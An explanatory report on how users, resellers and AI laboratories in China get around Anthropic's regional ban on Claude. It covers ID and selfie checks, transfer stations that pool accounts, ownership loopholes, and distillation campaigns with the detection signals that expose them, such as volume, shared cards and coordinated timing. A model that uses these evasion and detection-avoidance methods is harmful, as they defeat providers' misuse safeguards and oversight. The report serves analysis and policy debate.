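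Domestic models probably contributed little to the gap. Ernie Bot became the first major Chinese chatbot to open to the general public on 31 August 2023, after the gap had appeared. Other foreign models had few users and similar regional restrictions. Still, the researchers could not entirely rule out the use of other models. The evidence is also weaker for the months after February than for the first ten weeks, when there was no significant gap.

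The paper has no direct evidence of how the scientists reached ChatGPT. It points to a trade in accounts, foreign phone numbers and suitable IP addresses that developed soon after launch, and to people who ran intermediary servers for others. Many scientists in China probably already had a VPN because their government, like Iran's and unlike Italy's, blocks foreign sites they need for work.

### One abstract at a time

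Polishing an abstract takes a single request of a few hundred words. A scientist can borrow a friend's account for it, buy a cheap one, or send the text to someone abroad. If OpenAI closes the account the next day, the scientist still has the edited abstract. The classifier also gives the same result for someone who used ChatGPT once and someone who used it every day, so the study measures how many papers were written with ChatGPT's help, not how much it was used. Most of the Italian programmers had even less at stake, because they had lost a free service for a few weeks and OpenAI wanted them back.

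There is fairly strong evidence from 2023 that checks on location and phone numbers did not stop determined individuals from getting occasional help from a chatbot. Some of the methods they used would work even under much stricter checks, because a friend with a legitimate account can pass an identity check and still paste in someone else's abstract.

The same evidence provides little information about a software company that needs a model all day, every day. Such a company would send too many requests to go unnoticed on a friend's account, and losing the account mid-project would disrupt its work. The Italian programmers and the scientists in 2023 also didn't have to show an identity document, whereas some Claude users did in 2026.

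## Claude in China: account checks and resellers

Many Chinese programmers rely on Claude even though Anthropic doesn't offer it in China and now checks its users more strictly than OpenAI did in 2023. In Wired's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* (2026), academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies say they prefer Claude to domestic models for writing code. Zilan Qian, who studies this market at the Oxford China Policy Lab, told Wired in June that Chinese models were six to nine months behind American ones and that developers could easily tell.

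Like Iranians, Claude users in China face both a government filter, the Great Firewall, and a company's refusal to serve them. Anthropic's block is harder to get past. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, writes that the Chinese government has little interest in keeping developers away from American models. Wired found that people in China can generally keep a ChatGPT account with a VPN, a foreign phone number and an international payment method. Claude users who took the same precautions still frequently reported suspensions.

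### From IP addresses to selfies

Each of Anthropic's checks has produced a trade in whatever a user needs to pass it.

| Check | What it tests that a VPN cannot change | Reported response |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Nothing | VPNs and other servers abroad |
| Phone number | Whether the user can receive a code on a foreign number | Suppliers of foreign numbers |
| Card and billing address | Whether the user has a foreign means of payment | Card sellers, and resellers who accept yuan |
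| Government ID with a live selfie | Whether a real person matches the document | Forged documents, and people recruited to pass the check |

The first check alone stops few people. Qian mentions using Claude in mainland China through a VPN server in Singapore without having to show identification. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026. Some of that use may come from people in China whose VPNs make them appear to be in Singapore, much as Iranian traffic seems to have inflated Azerbaijan's figures for ChatGPT. But Singapore is also a rich country with many technology companies, so we can't tell from its ranking how many of its apparent users are in China.

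Sellers can supply a foreign phone number cheaply because the user may need it only to receive a code. A foreign card is harder to get. The bank has normally checked the cardholder's identity, so Anthropic can rely on that check without seeing any documents itself. But the card doesn't identify the user when someone else pays, which is one reason resellers do well.

Anthropic began verifying identities in April 2026. Osawa's *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* reported that some customers had to provide a government-issued photo ID and a picture taken with their phone or webcam. Until then, Osawa wrote, Anthropic had "quietly flourished" in China because technology companies and startups there were getting round its restrictions. Qian says Claude was the first major consumer AI service to check identity this thoroughly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership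 Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that access from an unsupported region, or signs that someone is reselling Claude without permission, can trigger a check.

According to Qian, account sellers can get around this check by using AI to fake the document and the face, or by paying real people in lower-income countries to complete the verification. The claim about paying people rests on informal conversations and desk research. It is plausible because other companies' identity checks have produced a similar trade, but nobody has measured how many Claude accounts are verified this way.

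A more basic weakness is that all these checks verify the person who opens the account, who may not be the person who uses it. A live selfie shows only that someone with a valid document was in front of a camera once. Anthropic can repeat the check, as it did with some users in November, but a seller who can still reach the original person can have them complete it again.

Qian concludes that blocking access rarely stops determined users and mainly raises their costs. That is probably true of the people Qian describes, but a study of resellers leaves out anyone who gave up on Claude and switched to a Chinese model such as DeepSeek. There is no good estimate of how many did.

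### The closures of October and November 2026

In October 2026, VPN users in Hong Kong and Russia reported that Anthropic had closed their Claude accounts, in some cases just after they had shown a Russian passport. EconoTimes reported mixed results for Chinese passports. One subscriber said Anthropic accepted the passport but later withdrew access. Another passed a review on 31 October, faced a second on 12 November and lost the account. Others kept using Claude after similar checks. Around 11 November, some people who had paid for a year or longer reported new requests for identification, and others said their work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had been interrupted. Anthropic had published no totals for checks or closures by 12 November.

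An updated usage policy took effect that day, and Russian media treated it as the start of a new ban. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), for example, said in its headline that Anthropic had tightened its rules for Russian companies. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the May and November versions of Anthropic's page on supported regions and found them identical. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, also describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules.

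The rules exclude three groups:

- people who are physically in an unsupported region
- companies registered there and their employees, wherever the employees are
- companies elsewhere in which people or organisations from such a region hold a controlling stake.

Although the press was wrong about the rule, many users were probably right that it had become harder to keep an account. Anthropic expanded its systems for finding violations in August and September, and users reported more checks in the following weeks.

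A passport is weak evidence of eligibility under these rules, because none of the three groups is defined by nationality. A Russian citizen who lives in Berlin and works for a German company is eligible, while a German citizen who lives in Moscow is not. A Chinese or Russian passport does make it more likely that the holder lives or works in an unsupported region, so Anthropic can reasonably treat it as one sign among several. The mixed results for Chinese passports suggest that it does, since nobody with one should have passed if Anthropic were closing accounts on nationality alone. Inconsistent reviewing could also explain the results.

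### How a transfer station works

Many people in China never face these checks because they buy access from someone who has already passed them. The simplest product is a ready-made account. Chongluadao (2026), a Vietnamese anti-scam organisation, says that less technical users buy Claude accounts on shopping sites such as Taobao. Anthropic constantly finds and locks these accounts, but buyers who only want to try Claude or use it occasionally accept the risk. Sellers on Telegram also offer ChatGPT and Gemini subscriptions.

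Heavier users can go through what Chinese developers call a "transfer station", a reseller whose server abroad forwards requests to a foreign model. The customer's software sends each request to the reseller, which passes it to Anthropic under one of its own accounts and returns the answer. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and don't need a VPN or a foreign card.

Qian describes a supply chain with three main levels. The top level consists of suppliers who register or buy accounts in bulk and the businesses that provide them with phone numbers, payment cards and verified identities. The transfer station in the middle spreads requests over its accounts and replaces those that Anthropic closes. The bottom level is the station's customers, who include individual programmers, companies, app makers and smaller resellers. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, and most participants never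 deal with each other directly. If Anthropic shuts down one station, the account suppliers and customers remain, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours.

Pooling accounts also solves the problem of continuous use. Suppose Anthropic detects and closes 2% of such accounts every day. The chance that a single account lasts 30 days is:

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

A programmer with one account would have a 45% chance of losing it within a month, perhaps in the middle of a project. A station with 100 accounts would lose about two a day, but its customers might not notice as long as it could buy replacements. The 2% daily closure rate is invented, but the same reasoning applies at any rate where the station can afford to replace the accounts it loses. The scientists who used ChatGPT in 2023 could put up with losing an account because they needed it only briefly. Transfer stations make account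 closures tolerable even for people who need Claude every day, because the reseller takes the loss.

Stations are hard to detect partly because they resemble legitimate customers. A company that has built an app on Claude also sends requests to Anthropic from thousands of different people. Authorised intermediaries such as OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models through one account, forward requests in the same way but under open agreements with the model makers. OpenAI has begun to address this problem by vetting intermediaries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), OpenAI chose 20 November as the date to start screening services that give users direct access to its models.

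Qian argues that transfer stations also undermine AI safety measures, because the operator rather than Anthropic controls how the model handles these users' requests. This overstates the operator's control, since Anthropic still runs the model and can read every request that reaches it and refuse the harmful ones. But Anthropic loses the link between a request and a person, because dozens of customers may share an account and each customer's requests may be spread over dozens of accounts. Someone who divided a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions would be harder to notice, and if Anthropic closed an account over one of those questions, they could carry on through another.

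### Why access costs so little

AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. Transfer stations usually charge 1 yuan for tokens that cost $1 from Anthropic, which is roughly 14% of the official price at about 7 yuan to the dollar. Qian puts the usual range at 10% to 30% of official prices, with a few offers at 5%.

Some of the discount comes from buying cheaply. Resellers collect the free credit that Anthropic gives new accounts, buy up other people's unused allowances and take advantage of discounts meant for companies or universities. They also divide flat-rate subscriptions among several customers. Anthropic's Max plan costs up to $200 a month, but a heavy user can get far more out of it than $200 would buy through the API. A reseller who charges 14% of the API price recovers the cost of the plan once its customers have used:

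$200 / 0.14 ≈ $1,430 worth of tokens at official prices

Everything after that is profit until the plan's usage limits apply or Anthropic closes the account. Other accounts cost the reseller almost nothing because someone paid for them with stolen cards. Qian could not establish how common these accounts are.

A dishonest reseller has two further sources of income. It can charge for an expensive model and send the request to a cheap one, and it can keep and sell its customers' data. Every prompt and answer passes through its server, including customers' code, and records of a strong model solving real programming problems are useful for training other models. Several Chinese developers say that resellers profit mainly from the data and offer cheap tokens to attract customers. Collections of Claude's reasoning circulate online without a clear source, but Qian found no proof that resellers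 systematically sell their logs. The low prices aren't proof either, since heavy use of a subscription may be enough to explain a price of 14%.

The real saving can also be smaller than it looks. A programming tool sends much of the same material with every request, such as the files it is working on. Anthropic charges very little for repeated material if it comes from the same account, because it can reuse work it has already done. A station that keeps switching accounts loses this discount, and its customers pay the station's full rate for everything. Suppose that 90% of a request is repeated material, that Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for it, and that the cost of the model's answers can be ignored:

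- cost from Anthropic: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of the full price
- cost from a station that charges 14% for everything: 14% of the full price

The customer saves about a quarter of what Anthropic would have charged, rather than the advertised 86%.

Even so, these prices are an important difference from Iran, where a paid VPN adds a cost to platforms that are otherwise free. In China a reseller can be cheaper than the official service, so the ban may not discourage use through price at all. Some customers also come for the low prices rather than because of the ban. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists both high official prices and regional restrictions among the reasons such services exist. If Anthropic opened Claude to China at its normal prices, some programmers would probably stay with their transfer station.

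### What buyers receive

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, investigated whether resellers supply the models they advertise. They searched the code published with academic papers and found 17 resellers whose services had been used in 187 papers. They then tested three of the 17 in depth, on eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They tested no Claude models, so the results apply to Claude only by analogy.

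In the most quoted result, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly on a test based on the American medical licensing exam when bought directly from Google, but only about 37% through the three resellers. Its score on a legal test was also at least 40 points lower through the resellers.

The audit doesn't establish that the medical result came from model swapping, though Qian cites it as an example. The researchers also used a fingerprinting tool, which sends a model chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. The tool identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers. On the medical questions, the three resellers also agreed with Google's own service at nearly the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65%. Such similar rates would be unlikely if each reseller had picked its own substitute. The resellers may have bought from the same supplier,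 or something may have cut the model's reasoning short. In either case, customers got far worse performance than they had paid for.

The evidence of swapping is better for the other models. The researchers tested eight models at each of three resellers, and the fingerprint pointed to the wrong model in 11 of the 24 comparisons (45.83%).

| Sold as | Closest match | Resellers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | 2 |
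| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | DeepSeek Chat, which doesn't reason step by step | 2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | Another version of DeepSeek's model | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |

When the researchers tried the tool on servers they had set up, it wrongly flagged an honest one 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 comparisons would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance can't explain 11 mismatches. But only the six mismatches in the first four rows look like fraud. In the last three rows, the customer apparently got a larger or newer model than the one they had ordered. A reseller has little reason to do this on purpose, although running one model under two names may be simpler. The tool may also confuse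 closely related models, and the researchers' trial did not include the "mini" models.

One of the six is doubtful too. The tool matched the GPT-5 sold by one reseller to GLM-4-9B, which is far weaker at mathematics and science. Yet across all eight models, that reseller's scores on the mathematics and science tests averaged only 2.64 points below the official ones. A substitute as weak as GLM-4-9B would probably have lowered the average more. A second statistical test did find that this reseller's GPT-5 answers differed from OpenAI's, but GLM-4-9B may not be the reason.

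The audit therefore gives good evidence that some resellers cheat, but "almost half" is not a reliable estimate of how many do. The audit covers three resellers chosen partly for their popularity, and smaller ones could be better or worse. Customers can't easily tell whether they are being cheated, because a cheap model handles simple requests well enough and the real model might also answer a difficult one poorly.

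Customers also have little protection if something goes wrong. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing.

### The 5% to 7% of revenue

Anthropic has published one figure that might seem to measure the size of this market. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October as part of its plan to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports the filing's estimate that, between January and September, 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who broke its rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) gives total revenue for the period as $33.242 billion, so the customers in question paid between:

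- 0.05 × $33.242 billion ≈ $1.7 billion
- 0.07 × $33.242 billion ≈ $2.3 billion

The filing's total covers customers who broke any of Anthropic's usage policies or commercial terms, so it isn't an estimate of regional evasion. It could include fraud or other misuse by people in countries where Claude is available. The filing doesn't identify the customers or divide them by type of breach, so regional evasion could account for most of the total or a small part of it.

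Regional evasion could be larger than the estimate suggests, because it includes only customers whom Anthropic has identified. The company says the estimate may change as its monitoring improves. Revenue is also a poor measure of how much people use Claude through resellers, because someone who runs a transfer station on free credit and shared subscriptions may pay Anthropic little for heavy use.

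The figure gives an idea of what enforcement might cost Anthropic. The company expects these customers' share of revenue to shrink and warns investors that its growth may suffer. It also says that some of them may return through new accounts, in which case it would keep their revenue but the problem would continue. Anthropic is about to sell shares, so it has an obvious reason to want the revenue. But it has now told investors and regulators about the problem, which would make it awkward to ignore.

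### Chinese law and the relays

Transfer stations are illegal in China as well. AI services there must register and pass a security assessment, and most stations have done neither. Only one of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified had a valid company registration in China. Qian wrote in May that small operators could usually skip the AI service registration and assessment without punishment, but that the risk grew with the size of the business. In August 2026 Chinese police took action against relay platforms, which are the same kind of business.

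Iran's VPN sellers also traded openly for years in something officials disapproved of. The Chinese authorities have a further reason to object to transfer stations, because they send Chinese companies' code and documents through unsupervised servers. The authorities could act on that concern and still accept developers using Claude by other means.

### Anthropic's reasons and the cost to bystanders

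Anthropic restricts access mainly for national security reasons. In its 2025 statement on unsupported regions, it argues that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies would find it hard to refuse wherever they operate. Anthropic also wants to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns in its stock market filing that future US rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China or require technical controls on access.

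The argument about legal compulsion is strongest for companies. It is weaker for a student in Shanghai who uses Claude for homework, but Anthropic can't easily tell that student from an employee of a state laboratory, and a transfer station mixes their requests together. The restrictions also hurt some people who were never their target.

One cost is mistaken closures. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), the company can suspend or end a customer's access if it suspects a breach, without having to prove one. Even an accurate system will make many mistakes when most users are legitimate. Suppose that 2% of users are in excluded regions, and that Anthropic's checks catch 80% of them and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. As shares of all users:

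- correctly flagged: 0.02 × 0.80 = 1.6%
- wrongly flagged: 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 1.0%

Nearly four in ten of the flagged accounts would belong to eligible people. These rates are invented, since Anthropic hasn't published the real ones. Chinese and Russian citizens living abroad are probably the most likely to lose an account by mistake, since their passports count against them even when they meet every condition. Mistakes may also be hard to correct. Some users told EconoTimes that they couldn't change the type of document they had selected when asked for a second ID, and that support pages kept redirecting them.

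The restrictions also reduce users' privacy. Eligible users asked for identification must provide a government document and a photograph or risk losing their accounts. People who avoid the check by using a transfer station give their prompts to a stranger, and Chinese developers warn of fraud and blackmail based on leaked conversations. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects that such restrictions may hurt honest developers and scientists without keeping out the intended targets, though it condemns gaining access by fraud.

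Researchers who never use a reseller can be affected too. Zhang and colleagues examined 92 projects from two leading AI conferences that used models through an API, and found that 21 had used one of these resellers. If the reseller supplied a different model, a paper may report results for GPT-5 that came from another model, and other researchers will be unable to reproduce them. This is a particular problem for safety research. When the auditors tried to trick Gemini 2.5 Flash into giving harmful answers, the resellers' versions often looked safer than Google's own, so a study that relied on them would have underestimated the risk.

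The people recruited to pass identity checks may be harmed the most. Qian points to an earlier trade in accounts for Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that verifies people by scanning their irises. Sellers collected scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold the scans for less than $30 each. Whoever buys a person's face scan and identity document to open a Claude account can reuse them to open a bank account or take out a loan, and that person may be held responsible. It is unknown how much Claude's checks have added to this trade, because the same recruits can also supply identities for banks and cryptocurrency exchanges.

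## Companies that route around Claude's regional ban

A company that relies on Claude needs it to work for all its engineers every day, while a lone programmer who loses an account can buy another or manage without it for a day. Companies can also get around Anthropic's ban in ways that individuals can't, by buying through a subsidiary in a country that Anthropic serves or through a cloud platform. AI laboratories that want to distil Claude (train their own models on its answers) need millions of exchanges.

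### From location to ownership

Before September 2025, a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Singapore and buy Claude there. The subsidiary's address, phone number and bank account could all be genuine. Anthropic said that companies from China and other excluded places were still getting access through such subsidiaries. On 4 September it extended the ban to organisations whose owners control them from an excluded place.

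The rule's 50% threshold counts indirect as well as direct ownership, and indirect ownership can be hard to measure. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a Dutch holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the two stakes gives:

0.6 × 0.6 = 36%

By this measure, the Singapore firm is below the threshold. But a test of control would exclude the firm, because the Beijing company controls the holding company that controls it. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how to count such chains, though its emphasis on control favours excluding the firm. The announcement also gives the 50% test as one example of what the rule covers, so a smaller stake with special voting rights might be enough to exclude a company.

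Anthropic receives an IP address with every request, but nothing in the request shows who owns the customer. To find out, Anthropic has to ask the customer, search company registers that may list only the immediate shareholder, or guess from how the accounts are used.

### Subsidiaries, expense claims and clouds

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that several Chinese companies were still using Claude. The Free Press Journal summarises three methods:

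- Ant, the Chinese financial company behind Alipay, gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity.
- ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions that they used through VPNs.
- Some companies used foreign subsidiaries to get Claude through cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure.

Each method leaves Anthropic with a different problem. Ant's accounts came through a real company in a supported country, so only that company's ownership broke the rules. ByteDance's engineers looked like separate individuals, so if Anthropic closed one account, the rest of the team could keep using Claude. A company that uses Claude through Azure is also Microsoft's customer, and Anthropic may need Microsoft's help to find out who owns it.

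These practices reportedly break Anthropic's terms but not American or Chinese law. The companies therefore risk losing their accounts, but probably not prosecution. The operators of most transfer stations, however, are breaking Chinese law.

Anthropic replied that it prohibits access from China and works with its partners to find and ban violators. It also said it is the only frontier AI company that refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled subsidiaries abroad. If that is true, Ant's Singapore entity could buy a rival American model openly. Neither the Free Press Journal nor The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) includes a reply from Ant or ByteDance.

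Anthropic has since looked for other signs of a user's location, such as their computer's time zone. The News International also reported that Anthropic blocked payments from Chinese banks. But by late October, Claude's payment page offered UnionPay, China's main card network, and let customers choose China as their billing region, according to TMTPost's *Claude封号简史*. Anthropic may have meant these options for Chinese customers living abroad, so they don't prove that it had relaxed the ban.

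### Sixteen million exchanges

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI laboratories of improving their own models by extracting Claude's abilities. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the exchanges concerned programming, reasoning and the use of software tools, where Anthropic considers Claude strongest.

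The laboratories reached Claude through commercial resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms. It mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A laboratory that can switch models that quickly has access reliable enough to plan around, which few individuals using resold accounts have.

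Anthropic says it identified all three laboratories with high confidence. It relied on IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their platforms. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check these attributions. It also competes with the laboratories it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for stricter controls on chip exports. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee eleven days earlier. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, OpenAI also described routes through third-party services that hid where accounts came from. OpenAI's account makes the general pattern more credible but doesn't confirm Anthropic's counts.

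### The White House memo and the later accusations

The US government took up the accusations in April. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require a public list of organisations responsible for extracting American models and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. The memo described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports that the memo promised the government would promote information sharing between developers, help them detect extraction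 and look for ways to hold those responsible to account.

In June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that makes the Qwen models, of running the largest distillation campaign known at the time. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* puts it at 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The campaign started a day before the memo and continued for six weeks after it, so the memo evidently didn't deter whoever ran it.

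Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) named seven Chinese laboratories and gave totals for five of them. The last column below converts these totals to daily averages.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
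| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's two-week total is about 80 times its total in the February disclosure. The periods differ in length, and the shorter ones may cover unusually busy weeks, so the daily averages are not a reliable ranking. They do show that large-scale access continued for months after Anthropic publicly accused some of the same companies.

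Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, through 5,380 accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, asked Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person, and Moonshot passed the request to Claude. Anthropic's ban is meant to exclude such users, but this one reached Claude without trying to.

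The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that a US intelligence advisory also named six Chinese firms around this time, and that Beijing rejected its claims. Replies from the firms themselves are harder to find. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had strongly supported the investigation behind the accusations. Independent evidence is desirable because the two US companies have an interest in the outcome, though they also hold the records that would reveal a campaign.

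### How volume gives a network away

A single request made for distillation can look harmless. Anthropic's February post gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which many ordinary customers might want. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send slightly different versions of it tens of thousands of times. Training a model takes many examples of the same kind of work, so a laboratory can't vary its requests as much as ordinary customers would.

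Running many accounts together also leaves traces. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in matching patterns at coordinated times. Anthropic took this as a sign that one operator was dividing the work among them. Thousands of unrelated people wouldn't normally share a card or start and stop sending requests together.

The operator can make each account less conspicuous by buying more of them. Alibaba's reported campaign in the spring lasted 45 days, so the average account sent:

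28,800,000 / (45 × 25,000) ≈ 26 exchanges a day

A programmer could easily send that many. At the later peak, Anthropic counted nearly 3 million exchanges a day from just over 3,500 accounts:

3,000,000 / 3,500 ≈ 860 exchanges a day

That is one request every 100 seconds, day and night, which is much easier to notice in a single account. Spreading the requests over thousands more accounts avoids this problem, but each new account may share a supplier, a card or an address with the others.

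Anthropic says it tries to trace a group of accounts to one organisation and act against all of them, rather than banning them one at a time. Even this may not end a campaign. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first, of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second.

These methods are much less useful against companies that use Claude for ordinary work. Ant's engineers presumably sent varied requests about their own code during office hours. They may also have shared a payment method and an internet connection, but employees of legitimate customers do that too. Anthropic can therefore detect a laboratory from its traffic but miss a Chinese-owned software firm, even though the ownership rule applies to both.

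### What the October figures measure

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested through distillation by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, explains that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, the working that Claude writes before it answers, which is especially valuable for training another model. The figure doesn't measure how many Chinese companies had stopped using Claude.

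*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article in the Chinese financial press, reports that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after an attack began. At Alibaba's peak rate, an account would send about 70 exchanges in two hours. Only some accounts were caught that quickly, and the average time to a ban could be much longer.

Anthropic also reported a false-positive rate below 0.1% for the classifier that detects attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. If this is the share of legitimate requests that the classifier wrongly flags, it would block fewer than 1,000 of every million. The rate doesn't measure how often Anthropic mistakes an eligible customer for one in an excluded region, because it applies only to this classifier. It also doesn't measure how many attacks the classifier misses, since a classifier that never flagged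 anything would have a false-positive rate of zero.

Counts of banned accounts have the same limitation. The 24,000 accounts in the February disclosure could be 80% of 30,000 or 10% of 240,000, so we can't tell from the count alone whether Anthropic found most such accounts.

The Alibaba figures show how much a count can change. Anthropic's June accusation covered 28.8 million exchanges up to 5 June, while its September report attributed 151 million to Alibaba between May and July. Even if all 28.8 million had fallen in May or later, this would leave:

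151 − 28.8 ≈ 122 million exchanges

Either Alibaba made these after 5 June or Anthropic missed them in its first count. If Alibaba made them all after 5 June, it would have averaged about 2.2 million a day through the end of July, which is possible given the peak of nearly 3 million. Both explanations may be partly right, but the published totals don't show how many each accounts for.

The reported fall of 90 to 99% may have a similar weakness, because Anthropic can measure only the distillation it recognises. If some laboratories changed their methods after the new safeguards and escaped notice, the measured amount would fall by more than the real amount. Still, making Claude's reasoning harder to obtain should help even against laboratories that Anthropic hasn't identified, because the safeguard doesn't depend on knowing who they are.

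A laboratory can also learn a lot from what remains available. In a test that 许 describes, Anthropic trained one model on Claude's full reasoning and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark and the second 71.8%, so the summaries reduced the benefit, but the second model could still program well. We'd need the second model's score before distillation to know how much of its ability came from Claude.

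Stricter safeguards can also push laboratories towards other models. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, after the safeguards made the results worse. Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and a rival American company's leading model because they thought both had weaker safeguards. Anthropic urged other companies to adopt similar defences in its October announcement.

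Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens' worth of requests from distillers. It has also tightened usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning and, since 24 September, has charged for some of the requests it blocks. Charging makes repeated attempts more expensive, but legitimate customers also pay when the classifier makes a mistake.

### A few laboratories or a whole market

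Qian objects that official reports describe a broad resale market as if it were a tool of a few laboratories. The White House memo is open to this criticism because it describes the tens of thousands of proxy accounts as part of coordinated campaigns. Anthropic's February post is more careful, saying that laboratories bought access from commercial services that also had other customers.

Anthropic's September report is good evidence for Qian's view. Some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even the laboratories were sharing suppliers. Chinese resellers also supplied a studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, the studio used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 users. In a separate 30-day search for activity linked to institutions of hostile states, Anthropic found about 35 research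 projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The number of accounts also supports this. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. The 24,000 accounts in the February disclosure amount to 1.7% of that number. The comparison is rough because the bans covered every kind of violation, many of them unrelated to regional access, and the distillation accounts may date from a different period.

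Revenue gives another rough comparison. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Suppose that the requests Anthropic refused from distillers came to 10 trillion tokens and would have sold for an average of $5 per million:

10,000,000 million tokens × $5 / million tokens = $50 million

That would be 2 to 3% of what the rule-breaking customers paid. Both assumptions are guesses, and the refused requests are not counted in the revenue total. But unless the true amount was many times larger, distillation probably accounts for a small part of Anthropic's revenue from customers who break its rules.

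Anthropic says that one of the laboratories, MiniMax, also set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The reseller offers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect customers' exchanges for training. SenseTime, another of the seven laboratories, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. In May, Qian had found no proof that resellers systematically sold their logs. Anthropic's two cases don't show that the practice is widespread, but they make it more likely that demand for training data subsidizes some of Chinese programmers' cheap access.

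Qian is therefore right that most customers in the resale market are probably not laboratories, but Anthropic has good reason to treat the laboratories as an important part of that market. The difference affects which measures are likely to work. Sanctions could threaten Alibaba's business abroad but would have little effect on an anonymous reseller with thousands of small customers.

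## The June 2026 US order to cut foreign nationals off from two Claude models

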